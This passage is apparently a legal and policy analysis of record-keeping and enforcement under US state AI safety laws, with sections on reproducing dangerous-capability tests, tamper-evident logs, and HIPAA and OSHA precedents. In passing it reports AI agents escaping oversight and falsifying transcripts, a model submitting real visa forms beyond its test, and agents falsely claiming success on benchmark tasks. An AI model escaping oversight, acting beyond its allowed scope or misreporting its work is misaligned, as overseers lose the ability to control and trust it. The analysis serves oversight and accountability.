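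The exception does not apply to the claim that the company broke its framework. A company that accidentally skips a promised test has still failed to comply, although an honest mistake should reduce the penalty. The framework claim is therefore safer for a state to bring, as long as the framework is clear. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous. An honest misreading would help OpenAI against a claim about misleading statements, but against the framework claim it would have to persuade the court that its reading was correct.

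The Unfair Competition Law has no similar exception, and the state does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. That may be one reason California used it against OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice also accuses the company of acting "knowingly". The state does not need to prove this to win, but a judge can consider willfulness when setting the penalty.

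### How long a state has to sue

None of the three laws sets a deadline for suing, so each state's general rules apply. California's general rule, section 340 of the *Code of Civil Procedure* (Public.law), sets a one-year limit on any suit for a statutory penalty payable to the people of the state. In *Myers v. Eastwood Care Center* (1982, Justia), a case about a licensed care facility, the California Supreme Court applied that limit to the state itself and rejected a state official's argument for four years.

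Legislators knew about this problem before they wrote SB 53. The state's privacy law also set no deadline, and in 2023 Attorney General Bonta sponsored a bill to give his office five years. The bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1546* (2023), called one year "unreasonably short" because investigators need time to study technical systems with an expert, issue subpoenas, enforce them in court and interview witnesses. It added that a short deadline may force the state to sue before it has finished investigating. These reasons apply at least as strongly to investigations of frontier models. The subpoena to the Plastics Industry Association was more than a year old when the attorney general asked a court to enforce it.

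Seventeen trade associations opposed the 2023 bill, partly because they thought a longer deadline would push businesses to keep consumers' data for five years. The committee answered that businesses already had to keep it that long, in case the state's privacy agency took action. SB 53 also combines five years of record-keeping with a one-year deadline, but no agency can take action in the remaining four years. The same committee reviewed SB 53 in 2025, and the law passed without its own deadline.

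California's legislature has set longer periods for some penalties. An agency has five years from discovering the facts to seek certain hazardous-waste penalties, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*. The California Legislature's *CA AB287* extended the one-year period to three years for a penalty connected with the state's cannabis laws.

The state could try to delay the start of the one-year period. Under California's "discovery rule", a limitations period starts only when the person suing learns of the wrong or has reason to suspect it. In the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Experian Data Corp* (2024), the San Diego City Attorney had sued Experian, a credit-reporting company, for failing to notify people promptly about a data breach. The violation dated from September 2013 and the suit was filed in March 2018, after the Unfair Competition Law's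 four-year limit unless the discovery rule applied. Experian argued that the rule does not help a government seeking penalties, which is the US Supreme Court's position on federal penalties. The California court disagreed, reasoning that when a statute does not specify when the period starts, courts should assume the ordinary rules apply, including the discovery rule.

That reasoning would seem to cover SB 53, which is also silent. Severson & Werson's note on the case, *Unfair Competition, Limitations, Delayed Discovery Rule Applies*, adds that Experian's violation was particularly hard to discover. A breach of a redacted promise is even harder to discover, so the state would have a strong argument. But the case concerned the Unfair Competition Law, and a company would argue that the one-year limit on penalties is different.

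The discovery rule gives a government little help after a public accusation, because a government that has reason to suspect a violation must investigate it. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex on 10 February 2026, days after the release. If the one-year limit applies, California probably has until early February 2027 to seek an SB 53 penalty, unless OpenAI has agreed to pause the limitations period or a court decides that the violation continued after the release. The Unfair Competition Law would give the state until early 2030.

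New York generally allows three years to sue for statutory penalties under section 214 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, and its courts normally count from the violation, not its discovery. The attorney general has six years for a case under section 63(12). Illinois allows two years for statutory penalties, but its courts have long held that a time limit does not bind the state when it enforces a public right, unless the legislature clearly meant it to. The Illinois attorney general could argue that a law about catastrophic risk protects a public right and that no limit applies.

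The table applies these limits to the 1 March 2028 release, counting from that date. If the five years run from publication, the company must keep the redacted passage until 3 January 2033.

| Claim | Time limit | Last day to sue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 year | 1 March 2029 |
| Illinois act | 2 years, or possibly none | 1 March 2030 |
| New York, replacement RAISE Act | 3 years | 1 March 2031 |
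| California, Unfair Competition Law | 4 years | 1 March 2032 |
| New York, section 63(12) | 6 years | 1 March 2034 |

The employee came forward in June 2029, three months too late for an SB 53 penalty unless the discovery rule applies. New York and Illinois could still sue. Five years of retention is more than enough for penalties under the AI laws themselves, and in California it is about four years longer than the state normally has to sue. Only a section 63(12) case could be brought after the retention period ends.

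The comparison looks worse if the company never changes its framework, because the time to sue runs from each violation. The company could lawfully delete the passage in January 2033 and skip the test again for a second release in February. Investigators might then find the text gone, even though the second violation was well within every deadline.

### Destroying evidence

Once a lawsuit is likely, a company has a separate duty to preserve everything relevant, including messages, drafts and raw test logs that the AI laws never required it to keep. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school district had allowed a security video to be overwritten after an alleged assault on a student. A California appeals court held that the duty to preserve begins when a lawsuit is probable or likely, not when it is only a remote possibility. Routine automatic deletion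 is normally lawful until a lawsuit becomes likely, after which it is risky.

A judge can punish a company that destroys evidence by making it pay the other side's costs or barring it from presenting its own evidence on the point. The judge can also treat a disputed fact as proven, tell jurors that they may assume the missing document was unfavorable, or, in extreme cases, decide the whole lawsuit against the company. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that even careless destruction can justify a sanction if the other side shows that the lost material was relevant. Courts presume relevance when the destruction was deliberate.

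These rules also give the narrow duty some of the force it lacks under the penalty lists. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), an unsuccessful applicant for a teaching job alleged discrimination, and the school system had destroyed hiring records that federal rules required it to keep. The federal appeals court that covers New York held that breaking a retention rule can support an inference that the lost records were damaging. A state court is not bound by that decision but could follow it. If the company in the example deleted its redacted passage in 2030, a judge might let the state argue that the passage had promised the full test. The company might then lose the case because of the deletion, even though the penalty for the deletion itself would be small.

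The inference would not extend to the checklist or the manager's message, because no rule required the company to keep them. If the company deleted them before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, it did nothing wrong, and the state would have to rely on the employee's testimony. An early public accusation can therefore help an investigation even if officials don't act on it for months, because it may oblige the company to stop deleting records.

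### The incentive to write less down

Instead of destroying damaging records, a company can avoid creating them, which courts cannot easily punish. The manager could have postponed the test in a conversation, and the company could have used a checklist with no box for that test.

Courts have examined this behavior at Google, one of the large developers, in antitrust cases. In a lawsuit by Epic Games, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide whether to save chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours, although it had a duty to preserve evidence. The judge told the jury it could assume the lost chats were unfavorable to Google, and the jury found for Epic. In the US government's case over Google's search business, the judge wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he imposed no sanctions. Both cases concerned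 competition, not safety, but they show that a sophisticated company may train its staff to write with a future lawsuit in mind, and that the consequences vary.

A company may also be able to withhold a safety assessment as privileged if its lawyers requested it to give legal advice. The privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts, so the state could still ask what score the model got. But it would have to work out whom to ask and what to ask without having seen the document.

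Companies also have reasons to keep records. Engineers need test results to improve the next model, and a company may want records to defend itself. A writer who asked the testing team and got a written "yes" has better evidence of good faith than one who asked by phone and has only a recollection. So the good-faith exception probably does more than any penalty in these laws to encourage companies to document their tests. It gives the most encouragement to companies that expect their records to be favorable. A company that skipped a test gains nothing by recording the omission, which the state still has to prove.

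## Whether AI test records can be checked years later

An attorney general may obtain a company's test records years after the tests took place. An expert can then check them by rerunning the test or by regrading the model's saved answers. Rerunning the test requires the model and the original setup, and it gets harder every year. Regrading requires much less, but it is possible only if the company kept the answers.

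### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help with something like building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The score depends on the model and on many choices the testers make, so an outsider has to know those choices to repeat the test.

| What an outsider needs | Why it matters | What a system card usually gives |
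|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | A company may keep training a model after testing it, or test it without its safeguards | The model's name, and sometimes the exact version |
| Prompts and tasks | Wording and format affect how hard the test is | A description, but rarely the questions |
| Tools | A model can do more if it can search the web or run code | An outline |
| Sampling settings | They control how randomly the model chooses its words | Rarely anything |
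| Number of attempts | A model may fail once and succeed on the next try | Sometimes a number |
| Grading method | Graders may disagree about the same answer | An outline |
| Full transcripts | They show what the model did at each step | At most a few excerpts |

A framework normally contains none of these details, because the company writes it before testing any particular model. At most, it lists the tests and cut-offs.

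A test's answer format can change whether a new model appears more capable than an older one. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model picked one answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. The test's makers later asked both models to identify every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Outsiders could work out why the results differed because OpenAI had disclosed the format.

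*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a 28-item checklist for chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 items it summarized, 16 were fully or partly satisfied by at least one report. No report gave an example question or a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse, though companies may have improved since.

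Settings that look minor can matter as much as the format. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at one temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) and 20.4% at another. Yet *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of about 100,000 published results, covering 5,816 models, lacked at least one basic item, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where developers and outside groups had both published results, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. Most of these results came from ordinary benchmarks, not weapons tests, but there is little reason to expect better reporting of more sensitive tests.

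Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They accept that companies have good reason not to publish test questions about weapons, and propose that confidential reviewers see the sensitive material. They also propose that a claim nobody can check should not justify a model's release.

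A company can also keep its test questions without publishing them, so secrecy doesn't justify discarding a test. But the narrow duty will rarely preserve the details in the table, because companies seldom publish them. The replication clause in the older bills would have required companies to keep most of these details, though not the transcripts.

### How closely repeated tests agree

An outsider who reruns a test with every detail of the original will still not get exactly the same score. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on 500 programming tasks, using two kinds of supporting software and two temperatures. They ran each setup ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst scores for a single setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between runs.

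Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The "at least one" figure is more relevant for many safety tests, because somebody who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. A company that tests each task once will therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

Other studies found a similar pattern:

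- *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one setup five times. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of just 0.94, but on 16 of 32 test items the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.
- In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.
- *GameWorld* (2026) ran its whole benchmark ten times with two open models. The broad level of performance held up, but its creators warn against reading much into small differences.

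A safety decision is easier to check later if it rests on an average over many tasks than if it rests on whether the model could complete one particular task.

These studies used coding, office and game tasks, in which a model takes many steps and an early difference can change everything that follows. Scores on a knowledge test with short answers should vary less, but one answer can still noticeably change the score if the test is small. Claude Opus 4's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, on which one changed answer moves the score by three percentage points.

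Suppose a company's cut-off is 50% and its record gives the model's score as 48%. In 2031 an expert repeats the test and gets 52%. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is in the range Bjarnason and colleagues found, the difference between two honestly recorded runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A gap of four points or more would then occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the expert could not call the record false on that evidence alone. A repeat score of 75%, however, would be too far from 48% to explain by chance.

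A company could also exploit the variation between runs. If it ran the test ten times and kept only the lowest score, that score would on average be about 2.3 points below the model's true average, so a model that should score 50% would appear to score a little under 48%. Because the score would be genuine, only a record of all ten runs would reveal the selection.

### Tests that change after release

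The test itself may also change. An audit in *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular test of agents' computer skills. Some arose because outside software that the tasks relied on had changed since the test's release. Fixing the defects raised scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of agents hardly changed. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which drops some tasks and changes the time and computing power allowed for others. A record that gives only the test's name would not show which version the company ran.

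Hardware also affects test scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on the same benchmark differed by six points between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources.

Tests that let a model search the live web are even harder to check years later, because a search in 2033 will return different pages. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic avoided this problem in one evaluation by using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. A company that saved such a collection could give a later tester the same documents its model searched.

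### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating how likely each possible token is. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same question should produce the same answer every time. It often does not, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

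Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, because it rounds the 0.1 away. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers that run language models process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

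An AI company asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same.

The fix makes models run more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the improved version of the fix took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same method into SGLang, another program for running models. A company could use the slower version for safety tests, even if it preferred the faster one for its customers.

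Still, this method guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, since another chip or program version may round numbers differently. To get an exact match in 2033, an expert would need the company's 2028 chips and programs as well as its model. Without them, the expert could only compare averages over many runs.

### If the model no longer exists

None of the three state laws requires a developer to keep a model's weights, and without the weights nobody can rerun a test on that model. A successor with a similar name is a different model, so its score is weak evidence about the old one.

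Some companies have promised to keep model weights anyway. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or makes significant use of internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping models available to customers costs more, and that cost grows with each additional model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything seen at other labs.

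Anthropic made the promise mainly for other reasons, including research on past models and the models' possible welfare, and it does not mention versions that exist only for testing. Suppose a company tests a model in January, trains it for another month and releases it in March. The promise covers the March version. If the company relied on the January score and discarded the January version, an expert could test only the March version, and a different score might reflect the extra training.

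While a model is on sale, outsiders can test the public version, although its safeguards may block the dangerous questions. Once the company retires the model, only the company can run it, so outsiders would also need its cooperation. Models with published weights are an exception, since anybody can save a copy. Anthropic could also withdraw its promise, which is voluntary.

### Grading the saved answers again

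If a company keeps the full transcripts, an expert can check the score without the model. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tried something close to this. They took 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and examined the results of five AI agents. They made four checks:

1. They ran the benchmark's own grading program again on the saved output to see whether it gave the same result.
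2. They traced where each answer came from, to find out whether the agent had calculated it or made it up.
3. They compared the agent's claim to have finished the task with the result.
4. They repeated each task five times to see whether the score was stable.

The benchmark's own grading program, when run again, gave zero on some tasks that the benchmark had recorded as passes. Every agent had some passes with no visible calculation behind them and falsely claimed success on some tasks. Between 18% and 46% of tasks gave unstable results, depending on the agent, and this was the only check that required the agent. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks.

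An expert working for an attorney general could make the first three checks years later if the company had kept the transcripts and the grading program. The checks in this study looked for undeserved passes. The same files would also help a safety investigator, who would usually be looking for undeserved failures, where a model did something dangerous and the grader missed it.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) shows that saved work is much easier to check than to repeat. The researchers had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In the main experiment, they ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Scores from repeated runs of the same combination differed more than the average scores of the six combinations did. But when the researchers reran a program that an agent had already produced, its score matched the original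 to within about 0.0002, on a scale where most differences of interest were 0.01 or more.

Because the researchers had saved the programs, they could also find that 10 of the 312 attempts had broken the rules, including the seven highest-scoring ones. They could not have recovered the model in the same way, because the companies hosting the models did not disclose which build was running under each name.

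An expert could tell from saved answers that a test was too weak, but not what a stronger test would have found.

A company also has to decide in advance what to save. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* lists choices that engineers make long before any dispute, such as whether to keep logs for 30 days or 400, whether to record every request or one in a hundred, and whether to note which version of a model answered or only that the service did. Sampling one request in a hundred is sensible for finding software faults, but an investigator looking for one dangerous answer would probably miss it.

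### Showing that nobody changed a record

When a company has held a record for years, others may suspect that someone has altered it. Cryptographic hashes and trusted timestamps, both established techniques, can largely remove that suspicion.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273, and the hash of a file containing only the character 2 begins d4735e3a. The full hash is always 64 characters long, whatever the file's size. Nobody knows a practical way to work out an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash, or to make a different file with the same hash.

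A hash alone does not prove when a test record was made, so the company also needs a timestamp from an organization it does not control. Without one, if a model scored 58% on a test with a cut-off of 50%, the company could later change the score and compute a new hash for the altered record.

1. On 20 February 2028, the company puts the score, settings and transcripts in one file and computes its hash. Suppose the hash begins 3fa9.
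2. It sends the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping service. The service never learns what the file contains.
3. The service adds the date and time, signs the result with a secret digital key, and returns it as a receipt.
4. In 2030, an employee changes 58% to 48% in the company's copy of the file.
5. In 2031, an investigator obtains the file and the receipt. The investigator uses the service's public key to confirm that the receipt is genuine, then computes the hash of the file. It no longer matches the one on the receipt, so the file has changed since February 2028.

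If nobody had edited the file, the two hashes would match, and the company could prove that the record was at least three years old. Timestamps therefore help honest companies too. In the earlier example, a timestamp from 1 June would support the company's claim that it raised its cut-off that day, before releasing its model.

The company might also publish the hash of a redacted passage, so that it could not quietly replace the passage later. A short passage could be guessed from its hash, however. If it contained only a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The company could prevent this by adding a long random number to the passage before hashing it, but it would have to keep the number so that the hash could be checked later.

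### What hashes and timestamps cannot show

A false record can still match its hash. If OpenAI had hashed and timestamped the transcripts that its agents reportedly falsified in the Hugging Face incident, the transcripts would have passed those checks. The remedy is for a separate system that the agent cannot reach to record what the agent does.

A record can also be incomplete even if its hash matches. A company that ran a test ten times could timestamp only the lowest score. It could also timestamp two drafts of a framework, with cut-offs of 50% and 70%, and later produce whichever suited it better. This is harder if each log entry includes the hash of the one before, because deleting an entry from the middle then breaks the link to the next one. But an expert still could not detect a test that nobody entered in the log.

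A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. The company could have written the file a year earlier, or the night before the release to describe a test that never took place. A hash cannot restore a deleted file. If the company deleted both the file and the receipt, an investigator would have nothing to compare unless someone outside the company, such as a regulator, already held the hash.

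None of the three laws mentions these techniques. They would be easy to add, but timestamping the passages kept under the narrow duty would rarely settle a dispute about a test.

### Incident reports without evidence

The lack of a duty to keep evidence also matters after an accident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report safety incidents, but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. A company could file an accurate report in California within 15 days and then delete the logs it used to write the report, unless another rule prohibited this.

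The duty to preserve evidence for a likely lawsuit would often prevent records from being deleted, particularly if the incident had injured people. The gap in protection is therefore widest for near misses, when nobody is hurt or expects a lawsuit. Automatic deletion could also destroy evidence in the weeks before an incident comes to light, when nobody yet knows it is important.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an AI testing incident that was disclosed months after it began. Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October,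 and evidently still had enough information to reconstruct what had happened. A company that deleted its test logs after 90 days would have lost those from May by the end of August.

In October 2026, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. They are voluntary, so they do not fill the gap LaRoche identifies. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, argues more generally for "forensic readiness", which means arranging to preserve digital evidence before anyone needs it. For a frontier developer, that would mean keeping routine logs long enough for someone to notice an incident, and saving the logs, the model version and its settings as soon as one comes to light.

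### The costs of keeping more

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping test records. The 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected came to about 25.6 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Frontier developers run many more tests, but storing the records would still cost very little compared with training a model.

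Security is a more serious problem. A full record of a biological weapons test contains the questions and the model's most dangerous answers. Old model weights are also worth stealing, particularly those of a version without safeguards. The longer companies store this material, the more time thieves have to steal it. Companies can encrypt old records and keep them offline, but they cannot remove the risk entirely. A law that required them to keep every transcript would need to account for this.

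Privacy is the most difficult problem with keeping records that contain customers' conversations, as OpenAI's experience shows. The New York Times and other news publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. Three days later she refused to reconsider.

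OpenAI objected to the order to preserve user data in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling it "sweeping, unprecedented" and arguing that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. The district judge left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

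The two sides later agreed to end the order. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September, after about four and a half months, but the company had to keep those it had already set aside. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, noted that OpenAI also had to keep data from certain flagged accounts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million stored logs.

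Customer privacy is a strong objection to making AI companies keep everything, but a weak one to making them keep safety tests, because the test prompts come from the company's own staff or contractors and the transcripts should contain little or no customer data. Incidents in which a customer used a model to do harm are harder, since the best evidence may be that customer's conversations. A duty to preserve incident evidence could cover only the accounts involved and run for a fixed period, which would be much closer to the flagged-account arrangement than to Wang's original order.

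## What happened under other laws that rely on kept records

California's law is less than a year old, and no official is publicly known to have used text that a developer kept under it. Four older cases from other American industries give a better idea of how such duties work in practice. They concern hospitals' security paperwork, employers' injury logs, bankers' text messages, and the door plug that blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024.

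### Hospitals' security records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA, is the main US law on the privacy of medical information. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, doctors, insurers and the contractors who handle patient data for them to analyze the risks to their electronic records, reduce those risks and document what they did. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires them to keep each document for six years from the day they created it or the day it "last was in effect", whichever is later.

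The AI laws leave open whether a developer could delete a redacted cut-off that it was still using. The HIPAA wording, "last was in effect", would prohibit this.

The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the rule and mostly asks for the documents after something has gone wrong. Organizations must report breaches of patient data, and the office investigates every breach that affects 500 or more people. It opened 730 reviews in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. Of these, 663 followed reports of large breaches, two followed reports of smaller ones, and 65 came from press reports, repeated complaints and similar leads.

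The office closed 797 reviews that year and issued no subpoenas, probably because the law requires organizations to cooperate with a review and investigators can usually get documents by asking. The enacted AI laws give officials no comparable right.

These investigations can be slow. The office's report describes a review of Heritage Valley Health System, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, that began in October 2017 after press reports of a security incident. It ended in February 2024 with a $950,000 settlement over several potential violations, including the lack of an adequate risk analysis. The review took more than six years, which is longer than the retention period in the AI laws. *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, reports that on 23 April 2026 the office announced four settlements over ransomware attacks that had together affected more than 427,000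 people.

### What the health audits found without a breach

Investigations after breaches of patient data cannot show how well other organizations keep their records, because the organizations that had breaches may be worse than average. In 2009, Congress also told HHS to carry out periodic audits. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) gives the results of the largest round.

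The office grouped health organizations by type, size and location, drew names at random, and checked whether it was already investigating any of them. It audited 166 organizations and 41 of their contractors. Each had ten business days to upload its documents, and the office rated them from 1 (in compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt to comply). It checked 103 of the 166 on privacy and breach notices, and the other 63 on security.

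| What the office checked | Organizations audited | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a privacy notice on their website | 103 | 75 (73%) |
| Told patients about breaches on time | 103 | 73 (71%) |
| Put the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 36 (35%) |
| Put the required content in breach letters | 103 | 29 (28%) |
| Gave patients proper access to their records | 103 | 11 (11%) |
| Analyzed security risks | 63 | 9 (14%) |
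| Managed those risks | 63 | 4 (6%) |

A few organizations had no breach or no website, so the office could not rate them on every item. The contractors did little better on security. Only 17% had an adequate risk analysis, and 88% fell short on managing risks.

Most of these organizations had been subject to the Security Rule since 2005. More than a decade later, 54 of the 63 could not produce an adequate analysis of their risks. Some sent irrelevant documents, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage and a sign-off page for a code of conduct. Others sent template policy manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted them or put them into practice.

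The first and third rows suggest what a reader of AI frameworks might find. Three quarters of the organizations had publicly posted a privacy notice, but only about a third had written one with the right content. It is easy to check that an AI developer has published a framework, but the framework could still be thin.

The figures have some weaknesses as evidence. The office chose to test risk analysis and risk management because a 2012 pilot round had found problems there, so the results may overstate how badly organizations complied with the rule as a whole. Many of those audited were small, with individual practitioners or practices making up 83 of the 150 health care providers. Twenty of the 56 organizations that responded to draft findings on risk analysis said they had misunderstood the law or the request, so a few may have done more than their submissions showed. These weaknesses are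 unlikely to account for all of the 86% failure rate.

Reading the records did some good. The office asked for documents from several years, and one small provider sent a poor risk analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a thorough one from 2015. Other organizations replied to the draft findings with detailed plans to improve.

### Audits that led nowhere

It is unknown whether they carried out those plans, because the Office for Civil Rights did not check. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), a review by the department's internal watchdog, found that the audits had covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in the audited office's checklist. Two of the eight concerned security, and neither dealt with physical or technical protections such as access controls.

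The office had identified serious problems at more than 70 organizations. It opened follow-up reviews of three and did not require the others to correct anything. It had carried out no audits since 2017.

The office's main defense was that it lacked money. Between 2010 and 2023, the complaints it received each year rose from 11,426 to 46,401 and reports of large breaches rose from 2 to 721, while its investigators fell from 130 to 91. It also argued that it had designed the audits as voluntary help, and that forcing organizations to fix the problems auditors found might discourage them from taking part. The inspector general accepted the point about money but replied that organizations have to follow the law whether or not anyone audits them.

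In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed three of its four recommendations as implemented. It closed the other, on making sure organizations correct the problems auditors find, as unimplemented.

It is not clear how much auditing has happened since. The HHS web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, announces that a new round covering 50 organizations has begun. But the office's report to Congress says that it started no audits in 2024 because it lacked money. The round may have begun only at the turn of the year.

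These audits stopped for at least seven years even though Congress had required them by law. If an AI law gave a state office the power to read developers' records, but no budget or rule about what happens next, those reviews could stop too.

### Workplace injury logs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many American employers to keep a log of work injuries and illnesses. An employer must enter each case within seven days, complete an incident report, and prepare a year-end summary that a company executive certifies. It must keep all three documents for five years after the end of the year they cover. Traditionally, the log stayed at the workplace, where workers could ask to see it and OSHA inspectors read it when they visited.

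On 10 May 2006, OSHA began inspecting Volks Constructors, which had been careless with its injury logs since January 2002. In November, OSHA cited the company for 102 injuries missing from the log and 67 incomplete incident reports, among other failures, and fined it $13,300.

OSHA has only six months from the "occurrence" of a violation to cite an employer. The company last failed to record an injury in late April 2006, and OSHA issued the citations ten days too late even for that failure. OSHA argued that the failures were continuing. Because employers must keep the records for five years, it reasoned, an employer that never made a record violates the rule again each day until the five years end.

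In *AKM LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected OSHA's argument that the retention period extends the agency's deadline for penalizing a missing record. The court held that making a record and keeping it are separate duties, and that "one cannot keep what never existed". An employer's failure to make a record happens once, on the day the employer misses the deadline for making it. The court worried that OSHA could otherwise extend its own deadline by lengthening the retention period, so that a thirty-year retention rule would let it punish a missing entry thirty years later.

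In December 2016, OSHA tried to restore its reading with a new regulation that described the duty to make an accurate record as a continuing one. Congress voted to cancel it, and *Public Law 115–21* (U.S. Congress, 2017), approved on 3 April 2017, provides that the regulation "shall have no force or effect". Representative Bobby Scott, who opposed the repeal, argued in the Congressional Record (2017) that the regulation created no new duty and only gave OSHA the tools to enforce an old one. The OSHA Law Blog, a law firm's site, explains that the agency may not issue another regulation in "substantially the same form".

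Employers must keep injury logs for five years, but OSHA has only six months to cite them for leaving out an injury. An inspector who visits a workplace in December can read five years of entries and may see from medical or payroll records that many injuries are missing, but can cite the employer only for omissions since June. The older omissions are still useful as a warning about the employer.

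California's AI law has a similar mismatch between its five-year retention period and its one-year deadline for penalties. If a company released a model without running the test its framework promised, the state could try to get around the deadline by arguing that the violation continues for as long as the model is on sale. The company could reply, based on the *AKM* opinion, that the violation occurred when it skipped the test, just as Volks's violations occurred when it failed to make its entries.

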